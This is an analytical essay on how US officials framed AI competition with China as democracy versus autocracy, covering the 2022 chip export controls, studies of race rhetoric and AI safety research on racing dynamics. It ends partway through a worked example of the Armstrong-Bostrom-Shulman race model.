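The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights described the misuse of data and automated systems as one of the great challenges to democracy, and its examples came from American hospitals, employers, landlords and police forces. It treated AI as something that could damage democracy from within, whichever country led in the technology. This supports part of the democracy-against-autocracy framing, because a country that protected people in these ways would use AI differently from China. But the Blueprint had no legal force. It also stated that it did not limit the lawful activities of law enforcement, national security or intelligence agencies, where a comparison with China matters most.

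### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, Sullivan made the administration's most important statement about staying ahead at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private successor to the commission. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that American export policy had long used a "sliding scale", under which the country tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough, and that for foundational technologies, including the most advanced logic chips and memory chips, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

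On a sliding scale, officials allow exports of older products as newer ones appear, so the gap stays about the same, whereas under a fixed limit the gap grows as technology improves. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years and a country cannot buy anything better than today's. After two years the best chips elsewhere are twice as good as the ones it can buy, and after four years four times as good, unless it learns to make better chips itself. The commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations, and Sullivan was now setting no upper limit on the lead. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the old policy had assumed Beijing was running the same race as the United States, a few steps behind.

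Sullivan supported the change with two arguments. The first was that progress in so many other fields depends on these chips. The second was that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken them on the battlefield over time. His example was Russia. The United States and its allies had cut off its supply of advanced technology after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sullivan said that Russian forces were now using chips from dishwashers. That is a reason to want such controls in a war, but China and the United States were not at war. A policy of weakening an opponent in peacetime needs a further argument about what the opponent is likely to do.

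Neither of these arguments depends on democracy. Sullivan built his 2021 speech around the struggle between democratic and authoritarian uses of technology. In 2022 he mentioned competitors who might use American technology "against us or their own people" and gave the Summit for Democracy one sentence. He otherwise talked about investment, talent, chips and allies. The administration's case for staying ahead had become more demanding, while Sullivan, its leading spokesman on the subject, was saying less about political systems.

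Someone who accepts the regime claim could still defend his conclusion. If a democracy's lead protects the world from an autocracy's misuse of AI, a narrow lead is weak protection, because one breakthrough or theft could erase it. But under a policy with no upper limit, the United States would never have done enough, and every new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. Which consideration matters more depends on how quickly China could replace what it had lost, which nobody knew in 2022.

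### The chip controls of 7 October 2022

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), began to take effect before the public had commented on it. It worked at several levels:

| What the rule restricted | How |
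|---|---|
| AI chips | Exporters needed a licence to sell chips above set levels of processing power and data transfer speed, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI |
| Supercomputers | Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese supercomputer projects |
| Chip factories | Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or comparably advanced memory chips; officials would presume against granting one if the plant was Chinese-owned |
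| People | Americans needed a licence to help such plants develop or produce chips |
| Foreign goods | Some chips and other items made abroad with American technology came under the same rules |

The limits were fixed, as Sullivan's speech had implied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave three official grounds for them: China used these chips and computers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction; to make its military planning, logistics and autonomous systems faster and more accurate; and to commit human rights abuses.

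The two military grounds would apply to any powerful rival. Democracies and autocracies can both use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, and the United States does so. China's use of them threatens Americans because the two countries could go to war, most likely over Taiwan. China's political system may make such a war more likely, but the bureau did not argue this, and its military grounds did not depend on it.

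The human rights ground is closer to the regime claim, because it concerns how a government uses AI on its own people. There was evidence for it in a 2020 New York Times report that a surveillance computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, ran on Intel and Nvidia chips. But the rule was poorly suited to hindering repression. The police app that Human Rights Watch examined in Xinjiang relied largely on simple rules, and ordinary surveillance cameras can recognise faces with chips far below the new limits. A government that wanted above all to hinder repression would have targeted cameras, police databases and the companies that supply them, as the United States had begun to do with its 2019 blacklist.

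Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, made a broader claim in the announcement, saying the controls made it clear that American leadership in technology was about "values as well as innovation". The Bureau of Industry and Security did not otherwise mention values in the announcement, and it did not mention democracy. The rule applied to China but not to other autocracies such as Saudi Arabia or Vietnam. A year later, the bureau extended licensing to many more countries, partly to stop China from getting chips through them, and its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again cited China's military modernisation. The controls put the policy claim into effect, but the legal case for them rested mostly on rivalry with China.

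They also tested whether the techno-democracies would act together. The bureau said it had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but the United States acted alone. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies made much of the equipment China needed, stood to lose a good deal of trade and agreed to similar restrictions only in January 2023. Shared democratic values probably made the agreement easier, but both countries also depended on American technology and military protection, which would have given Washington influence over them anyway.

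### What the 2022 strategy counted as the threat

Five days after the controls, the White House published its *National Security Strategy* (2022). The strategy has a section on "the competition between democracies and autocracies" and says the two are competing to show which system "can best deliver for their people and the world". It mentions AI mainly in lists of important technologies. The White House wanted the United States to anchor an "allied techno-industrial base", keep competitors from exploiting American and allied technology, and "stand against digital authoritarianism".

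In the strategy, the White House answered a question the commission had left open, which was whether the problem was autocracy or hostility. It wrote that the most pressing challenge came from powers that "layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy", meaning that they sought to overturn the existing international order. It added that "it is their behavior" that threatened peace, and that many non-democracies did not behave this way. It did not think other countries had to be remade in America's image, and promised to work with any nation that supported a rules-based order.

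This makes the framing easier to defend but weaker. If behaviour is what matters, a lead in AI might be acceptable for a peaceful autocracy and unacceptable for an aggressive democracy. The White House could reply that behaviour and political system are connected. It blamed its rivals' troubles on "highly personalized autocracies", and Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February was a strong example, since no parliament or press could stop Vladimir Putin from ordering it. Democracies also start disastrous wars, as the United States did in Iraq, but their voters can remove the leaders responsible. A government that must answer to voters and courts is easier to trust with a powerful technology, though it may still misuse it.

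### Illiberal partners, spyware and American surveillance

The administration's choice of partners followed the strategy's looser standard. Singapore belonged to the AI Partnership for Defense, whose member militaries, Austin said at the 2021 summit, met several times a year to work on common norms. Vietnam, a one-party communist state, joined the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which included digital cooperation. In July 2022 Biden visited Saudi Arabia, and the two governments agreed to work together on 5G and 6G networks. The administration was also courting India, even though Freedom House had recently downgraded the country.

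The restrictions on Russia were a rough test of whether democracies were the more reliable partners, and a country's political system predicted fairly well, though not perfectly, whether it joined them. Most governments that joined were democracies, including Japan, South Korea and nearly all of Europe. But Singapore also restricted electronics exports to Russia, while India, the world's largest democracy, refused to take part and bought far more Russian oil than before.

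Defenders of the framing have a good answer to the charge that working with Vietnam and Saudi Arabia made it hypocritical. Neither country was a candidate to lead the world in AI, so working with them did not hand an autocracy the lead. The United States also fought Nazi Germany alongside Stalin's Soviet Union, and few people conclude that it made no difference which side won. The defense is weaker for the administration's other goal of limiting surveillance, because the Saudi police can use a new network for surveillance whichever country supplies it.

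Spyware was a harder case, because democracies made it and bought it. On 18 July 2021, five days after the commission's summit, a group of news organisations began publishing reports on Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone and read everything on it. The Israeli company NSO Group sold it to governments, with export licences from Israel's defence ministry. Its targets had included journalists and dissidents, and the reports linked its use to India, Mexico, Hungary, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The FBI had also bought a licence, though it said it had only tested the product. Pegasus did not depend on Chinese technology and relied little on AI, but it did much of what people feared from digital authoritarianism.

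The response also showed that open societies can correct such abuses. Reporters exposed the abuse, and that November the Commerce Department put NSO on the same blacklist as Hikvision, even though NSO was based in Israel, a close ally. The administration promised in its 2022 strategy to counter the illegitimate use of commercial spyware, and in March 2023 Biden barred federal agencies from using spyware that posed risks to security or human rights. Nobody in China could have forced a comparable retreat by the Ministry of State Security. But the US measures came only after years of sales, and they did nothing for people whose governments had already read their messages.

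American surveillance law caused a similar difficulty between democracies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also collect messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search. The government reported up to 3.4 million such searches for 2021, more than half of them in one investigation of Russian hacking. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data across the Atlantic, because American law gave Europeans too little protection from this surveillance.

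Biden signed an order to settle the dispute on 7 October 2022, the day his Commerce Department announced the chip controls. The order limited what the intelligence agencies could collect and set up a review body to which Europeans could complain. Critics objected that the body was part of the executive branch. Still, a European court had forced an American president to change the rules for US intelligence agencies, which is strong evidence that democratic institutions can restrain surveillance. It is also evidence that a democracy's surveillance needed restraining, and that leading in technology had not restrained it.

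### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials rejected the idea of a contest between systems from the beginning. In January 2021, before Biden's speech in Munich, Xi warned the World Economic Forum against building "small circles" and starting a new Cold War. Ahead of the Summit for Democracy, the Chinese and Russian ambassadors in Washington jointly accused the United States of drawing new dividing lines across the world. China's government then published a paper arguing that China was itself a democracy, as judged by results and by consultation with the people at every stage.

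Xi put the objection to Biden in person at Bali on 14 November 2022. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), he said that the "so-called ‘democracy versus authoritarianism’ narrative" did not define today's world. He added that the United States had American-style democracy and China had "Chinese-style democracy", and that neither country should try to change the other's system. NDTV's *China Has Chinese-Style Democracy* reads this as a direct answer to Biden's talk of an inflection point. Later that day Biden opened his press conference by praising the recent American elections, which he said had shown the "strength and resilience" of American democracy (Biden, *The President's News Conference in Bali, Indonesia*, 2022).

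The claim that China is a democracy is weak, since its citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of power or freely campaign against it. Xi could still be right that the division between political systems does not explain most of world politics. Indonesia, which was hosting the two presidents, was a democracy that wanted good relations with both countries.

The two governments published very different accounts of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) leaves out the exchange about political systems and does not mention chips. It reports that Biden raised concerns about Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, which the Chinese account omits. In the Chinese account, Biden said the United States respected China's system, did not seek a new Cold War, and had no intention of containing China or halting its economic development. The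 same account reports that Xi complained about a "technology war", "walls and barriers" and efforts to break supply chains, and said containment would only strengthen China's will.

The accusation that Washington was building blocs has some merit. Its new technology partnerships overlapped and had no common test for membership, but all of them excluded China. Biden's officials could point out that some members were not democracies and that most traded heavily with China, whereas the Cold War blocs traded little with each other. They could also point to Beijing's own alignments. In February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Xi and Putin declared a friendship with "no limits" in a joint statement that criticised other countries' blocs.

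Biden's reported assurance about China's economy is harder to reconcile with Sullivan's policy, because a country cannot easily keep the largest possible lead in a foundational technology without slowing its rival's growth somewhat. In the administration's defence, it had restricted only the most advanced chips, and trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion that year. After leaving office, Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach had been to "compete like hell" while managing the competition through intensive diplomacy.

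China's foreign ministry said that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December 2022 China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to discuss national security, a defence that any government can make, whatever its political system.

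## Why the framing spread: what studies of the rhetoric found

By the time Xi Jinping complained in Bali about a "narrative", researchers had been studying how Americans talked about AI for several years. Some counted words in news articles. Others read official documents closely and tried to explain why it had become so common to describe technology as a contest between political systems. Their explanations differ, and the available evidence only partly distinguishes between them.

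### Counting race language

In August 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Mainframes*, a study of more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*. The researchers looked for what they called the competition frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more governments, companies or other actors. Most writers who used the frame did so to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a policy change or to criticise the idea of a race.

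The number of articles that framed AI as a race grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. In the United States, the people who most often used this language to argue for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) took the same approach to a much larger collection, 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The paper compared descriptions of AI as a race with three other common descriptions of the technology.

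| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between states, companies or others | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | AI replacing human workers | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose targets without supervision | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

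Race language was the most common of the four frames, but it was rare. About 97 percent of the articles that mentioned AI used none of the four, and many only reported on companies' business. Much of the growth in race language reflected the growth in AI coverage. More than two-fifths of all uses came in 2020, but the share of AI articles using race language that year was about the same as the average for the whole period.

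These results seem to conflict with a November 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote that Google had found fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and now found more than 50,000. Both can be true, because the number of mentions can rise sharply while their share of AI coverage falls. Opponents of an arms race may also have contributed to the 2015 peak. That July the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling a military AI arms race "a bad idea", and a news story quoting it could count as an example of both the competition frame and the killer robots frame.

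The counting method was crude. The software looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry", so a battle between Google and Amazon counted the same as one between the United States and China. Three press-release services supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses (about 30 percent). In articles with the competition frame, AI companies made up 36 percent of the organisations mentioned and foreign governments about 1 percent. The collection left out the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

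The search may also have missed many articles. Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 and found "only six" in which the software had missed a frame. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 3,000 articles in the whole collection, almost as many as the 3,207 it found. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the true totals are probably much higher.

The counts are of little use for testing the regime claim, because nobody coded whether an article contrasted democracies with autocracies. A story about police cameras in Xinjiang would not count unless it also used the language of a race. The researchers noticed a possible frame about surveillance and intelligence, named it "Eye in the Sky", and left it for later work. A better test would be to search for articles with words such as "authoritarian" near "AI", then have people read them to see what each one said about political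 systems.

CSET's own position shows why race language and the democracy-versus-autocracy framing need separate counts. CSET thought that talk of an arms race obscured more than it revealed, but it accepted much of the framing. It wanted the United States to keep its lead in important areas of AI and to shape norms "consistent with democratic principles".

### Two readings of the official documents

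Retzmann, whose earlier work treated the race as a story built on comparisons of power, published a broader study in 2025 of American and Chinese documents from 2000 to 2023. The American documents include national security strategies, State of the Union addresses, the AI commission's reports, and the annual reports of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress. The Chinese documents are official papers and Xinhua reports in English. Bode and colleagues, who edited the group of articles that includes Retzmann's, studied only the American side, reading 118 official documents from January 2009 to March 2024. Of these, 15 came from the Obama administration, 48 from Trump's and 55 from Biden's.

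Retzmann dates the change to 2017 and 2018, when the Trump administration replaced engagement with great-power competition. Around the same time, officials began to describe a confrontation between democracies and autocracies, a framing Biden later made central. In 2019, for example, the review commission wrote that the Communist Party was promoting itself "as a model worthy of emulation".

Retzmann suggests that the framing caught on because it let Americans see their country as the defender of democracy when many thought it was badly divided. Officials often discussed competition with autocracies and divisions at home together. The White House's 2022 security strategy, for example, praised both parties' support for competing with autocracies and, in the same passage, acknowledged the passions tearing at the nation. Blaming technology also made democracy's troubles look more manageable,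 because it offered a clear cause and a single adversary.

In July 2019, The Intercept (2019) quoted Pete Buttigieg, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, as saying that China's "authoritarian model is an alternative to ours because ours looks so chaotic". He blamed the chaos on internal divisions and proposed investing in US competitiveness as a remedy.

This is good evidence that the story was useful to American politicians, but weaker evidence that domestic division caused it to spread. Americans were also bitterly divided over the Iraq war in the 2000s, but they did not turn China into the main enemy of democracy. Retzmann offers the argument only as one possible explanation. A version of the regime claim about technology also existed long before 2017, though it was much less prominent. In 2004 the review commission was already worried that China would use its growing technical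 abilities to "control the free flow of information", and it called this a direct concern for American security.

Bode and colleagues see a slower change that began in Obama's second term and had no single turning point. They divide the official story about technology into several themes, including the need for national technological strength, the protection of strategic industries, fragile supply chains, and the contest between democracies and autocracies. All support a larger story of great-power competition. In their account, the change built up without a plan as officials formed a darker view of Xi, opponents of engagement gained influence under Trump, leading Democrats changed their minds, and the pandemic exposed America's dependence on Chinese supplies.

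Bode and colleagues date the turn against China, while Retzmann dates the rise of one way of describing it, so the two studies disagree less about dates than they seem to. They disagree more seriously about how much weight to give the contest between political systems. Retzmann treats it as the larger story, which includes the fear of digital authoritarianism, while Bode and colleagues treat it as one theme among several. Retzmann's account implies that a democratic China would have seemed much less threatening to Americans, whereas Bode and colleagues' account implies that officials would probably have found other reasons to compete with it.

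Biden's speeches fit Retzmann's account better, while his administration's chip controls, which it justified mostly on military grounds, fit the account of Bode and colleagues. But they call the larger story "realist", after the school of thought that expects great powers to compete whatever their political systems. A claim that the rival's political system is the problem fits poorly in such a story.

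Neither study measured how common the regime claim was. Bode and colleagues chose documents by searching for words such as "technology" and "China". They expected to find certain themes, including "democracies versus autocracies". They say their coding does not aim to be replicable, and they leave a detailed analysis of AI to others. Their method is good for showing how officials connected their arguments, but another reader might sort the same speeches differently.

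### What companies gained from a Chinese rival

American technology companies had a simpler reason to talk about China: it helped them get what they wanted. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, went jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. In 2018 he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Transformer quotes him as warning that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

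Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to Transformer's account of *New Yorker* reporting. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The account depends on officials' memories years later. If the account is accurate, Altman's claim went far beyond anything in China's 2017 plan.

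Transformer's article draws on a then-forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI risk researcher, and three co-authors, including the article's author. They argue that companies have used the race with China to seek looser regulation, military contracts and favourable export rules. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

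Others had noticed this much earlier. The Intercept wrote in 2019 that Facebook and Google were using Chinese competition as a defence against regulation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued that talk of an arms race served to justify the expansion of large companies and fend off calls for restraint. This is consistent with the finding in *Mainframes* that people in the technology industry were among the main users of race language to argue for change, and with the commercial ties of several members of the AI commission.

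Companies have kept using the argument since 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, and contrasted AI built on democratic principles with "autocratic, authoritarian AI". In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, published in May 2026, China appears as an "all-purpose bogeyman" for people who oppose slowing down.

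But the industry could benefit from the argument without having started it, and the timing suggests that it adopted the argument late. Robert Work was warning of competition in AI in 2015, when Facebook wanted to enter China, and Google opened its Beijing laboratory in 2017. Lobbyists usually choose arguments that they expect legislators to accept, so their decision to invoke China may indicate that legislators were already worried about it.

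Companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, an AI developer that does not depend on those sales, has asked for tighter controls. If the idea of a race with China can support either policy, commercial interest helps explain who repeats it and what they ask for, but not why it convinces people. Zuckerberg could have made the same argument about a competitor from any country with looser rules, whether or not that country was an autocracy.

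Transformer also has interests, which it disclosed. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET, the source of the two counts of race language. The article is harder to dismiss as a defence of its funder because it names both CSET and the foundation among those who seem to have shaped Biden's policy. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the wider literature and found several common criticisms of the narrative, including that it serves commercial interests, exaggerates China's abilities and encourages both sides to arm. It attributed the narrative mainly to the tendency of officials and commentators to treat AI as a matter of national security, because AI has both civilian and military uses.

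### Race and civilisation

Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, described the rivalry with China differently in 2019, calling it "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". She also said that China would be the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian", though Japan, which fought the United States from 1941 to 1945, is an obvious counterexample. Chinese state media quoted the remark for years afterward.

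The two halves of Skinner's first statement differ on whether reform in Beijing could end the conflict. A country can change its ideology or its form of government, as Taiwan and South Korea did when they became democracies, but no reform could end a conflict between civilisations.

*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) argues that American talk of an AI arms race often shifts from differences in government to differences in culture. It compares the rhetoric with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1993 prediction that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations. In one example, Craig Smith, a journalist who was also a correspondent for the AI commission, attributed China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accepted controls "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In another, an American general said in 2023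 that the United States would use AI more ethically because it was a "Judeo-Christian society".

These cultural arguments about AI are poor. Taiwan shares much of China's Confucian heritage, yet it has competitive elections, a free press and independent courts. They also differ from the usual claim about regimes, which depends on institutions. Eric Schmidt and Work could call AI a "values competition" because of how the Communist Party governs, without supposing that Chinese people have different values by nature. Speakers who refer only to "American values" and "Chinese values" blur this distinction. The AI Now Institute adds that talk of a war of values between two countries treats the rest of the world as if it had no values of its own.

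McInerney also draws on the American panic about Japanese industry in the 1980s, which arose without being framed as a contest between democracy and autocracy. In 1982, two white car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death amid anger over jobs lost to Japanese competition.

The most serious modern example concerns scientists. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A programme aimed at spying for China would probably produce a high figure even without prejudice. The finding that the programme had grown to include cases with almost any connection to China is more troubling. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed to bar Chinese citizens from visas for graduate study in science and technology,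 which would also have kept out people who wanted to escape the Communist Party.

McInerney collected articles through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 for terms such as "AI arms race", then selected relevant ones to analyse. The examples show that such language was used, but not how common it was or whether it persuaded anyone. Racial prejudice probably made suspicion of Chinese researchers easier to accept, but it is a poor explanation for which countries officials treated as friends and which as rivals. Russia is the other main adversary in almost every American document since 2017, while Japan, South Korea and India appeared on lists of techno-democracies.

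### The case that Americans responded to China

The simplest explanation is that Americans were responding to changes in China. Bode and colleagues list many of these changes, although they treat them as background. Beijing made moves in the South China Sea and Xinjiang, and put economic pressure on Japan in 2010, the Philippines and South Korea in 2016, and Australia in 2020. At home, Xi reversed earlier steps towards openness.

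In February 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served under Obama, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the old policy of engagement with China had rested on false assumptions. One was that information technology would push China towards greater freedom, but the Party had used it to strengthen its control. Campbell and Ratner also credited the Trump administration with questioning those assumptions. Democrats gain little from praising Trump or admitting that their own side was wrong, so the article is better evidence of a sincere change of mind than a speech by a lifelong opponent of engagement.

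Europe's reaction also supports this explanation. In March 2019 the European Commission called China "a systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance", while describing it as a partner in other areas. European officials had no American self-image to restore and no domestic AI companies comparable to Google to protect. Their relations with Washington were poor at the time, and they had their own complaints about Chinese trade and investment, which makes it less likely that they were copying the US.

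In another version of the argument, China's growing power mattered more than its conduct. Graham Allison argued that war becomes much more likely when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. According to He and Heeks, other scholars have found flaws in how Allison chose his historical cases. His theory also predicts rivalry with any rising power, democratic or not. Even if it is right, it supports the claim about rivalry but leaves little for the difference between democracy and autocracy to explain.

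Chinese conduct explains why Americans became more hostile to China, but not why so many concluded that the US should respond by leading in AI. The camps in Xinjiang could equally have led the US to impose sanctions, admit more refugees, or adopt the limits on domestic surveillance that Nicholas Wright had recommended. To conclude that the US should lead in AI, people also had to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, and the Pentagon, the companies and the AI commission all influenced that belief.

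### What would tell the explanations apart

Timing does not help much in choosing between the explanations, because a change in rhetoric between July 2017 and October 2018 would fit all of them. In those months, China published its AI plan, the White House abandoned engagement, reports of mass detention came out of Xinjiang, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate, and Mike Pence attacked China's surveillance state.

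Private records would be more useful. If companies drove the spread of the framing, their phrases and requests should appear in officials' drafts, emails and meeting notes before officials used them in public. If Chinese conduct was decisive, the same records should show officials changing their advice after particular events, even where no company stood to gain. The AI commission's working papers might have shown some of this, but the released versions are too heavily redacted.

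Researchers could test the argument about American identity by checking whether politicians in less divided democracies, facing the same Chinese conduct, described AI as a contest between political systems as often as American politicians did. To separate the effects of regime, race and power, they would need to compare different rivals. For example, a survey experiment could give Americans news stories about an AI breakthrough that differed only in whether the country was democratic, Asian or militarily strong. This would vary one cause at a time, which the existing studies cannot do, but it would measure public opinion rather than the motives of officials.

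### Early warnings against talk of a race

Some researchers objected to race language before most of the documents in this debate were written. In early 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, warned of three dangers. Talk of a race could spread fear and crowd out careful discussion even if nobody was racing. An actual race could tempt developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. If someone won, too few people could end up with too much power.

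That November, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding made a related argument against the zero-sum thinking that the rivalry claim depends on. CSET, where Toner became director of strategy, later warned that belief in an arms race could lead great powers to disregard safety and misjudge each other.

These warnings have some historical support. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in 2022 that the United States had built up its nuclear forces partly because it wrongly believed that Nazi Germany, and later the Soviet Union, was ahead. There is also a little evidence that American rhetoric has weakened advocates of safety in China. Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the Trump administration had opened its AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.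 This is the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared, though one remark cannot show how Beijing makes decisions.

Supporters of the framing can answer that keeping quiet about a race does not stop it, and that a government that refuses to compete may be less safe if a rival is already building dangerous weapons. This reply is reasonable where there is good evidence of what the rival is doing. It is much weaker for a claim such as Altman's about a Chinese Manhattan Project, because no evidence for it ever emerged.

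The early critics could object to arms race language and still accept that China's political system mattered. *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast with Toner and Elsa Kania, covered both the problems with that language and the use of AI in human rights abuses. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about victory challenges the framing more directly, because it also applies to a democratic winner. Someone who accepts the regime claim would reply that voters and courts could restrain such a winner, but this assumes that a government or company with that much power would still have to obey them.

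## How AI safety researchers came to reason about rival states, 2013–2022

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh belonged to a small research community that began studying AI races before policymakers in Washington took much interest in them. Its members worried mainly that people might lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves, or that someone might use such an AI to gain lasting power. Some of them became safety strategists, people who work out what governments, laboratories and funders should do about the large-scale risks of advanced AI. They later wrote a great deal about China and the United States, but their best-known early work on racing named neither country.

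### Enmity in a race between unnamed teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented a mathematical model of a race to build the first true AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. The researchers assumed that the first such AI would be very powerful, a form of the power claim, and asked how careful the competing teams would be. A team could be a company, a laboratory or a country, but the paper mentions nations only once, in a sentence about building trust.

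The model has five parts:

- Capability: each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ.
- Safety: each team chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Winning: a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- Disaster: the winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.
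- Enmity: a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

Enmity is the loss a team suffers when a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

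In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra disaster risk of ε. With n equal teams, that happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if the figure is above 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they have more to lose from a rival's victory, and more when skill matters more than haste.

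The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to two teams, with μ set to 1 so that the greatest possible advantage in skill equals the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
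| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In every case the model covers, the race is safest when competitors don't know who is ahead, a result that surprised the researchers. If real races resemble the model, the country rankings in many AI reports could do some harm. But when enmity is moderate, partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge, so secrecy does not always make a race safer.

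Armstrong and his co-authors wrote that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

### What the regime claim adds to the model

In the model's terms, the regime claim is that a democracy should have high enmity towards an autocracy, because the result would be much worse if the autocracy won, even if its AI worked perfectly. The rivalry claim requires only some enmity, from any cause. A company that wants the profits for itself can have as much enmity as a government that fears tyranny. The model treats enmity as a preference and does not cover whether it is justified, the question that the evidence about Xinjiang and exported surveillance is meant to settle.

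A hypothetical example shows how high enmity could justify haste. Suppose a country that develops AI slowly runs a 10 percent risk of disaster and, if it avoids disaster, has a 50 percent chance of losing to its rival. Going fast raises the risk of disaster to 30 percent but lowers the chance of losing to 10 percent. If e is the level of enmity, going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5e) and going fast is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.1e). The first number in each product is the chance of avoiding disaster, and the bracket subtracts the expected loss from a rival's victory.

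The two choices are equally good when 0.2 = 0.38e, or when e is about 0.53. Speeding up is the better choice only when e is higher than that, meaning that a safe victory by the rival is worth less than about half as much as one's own. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rival also speeds up and regains its 50 percent chance of winning, with the risk of disaster still at 30 percent.

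| Enmity | Value of going slowly | Value of going fast | Value of going fast if the rival does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
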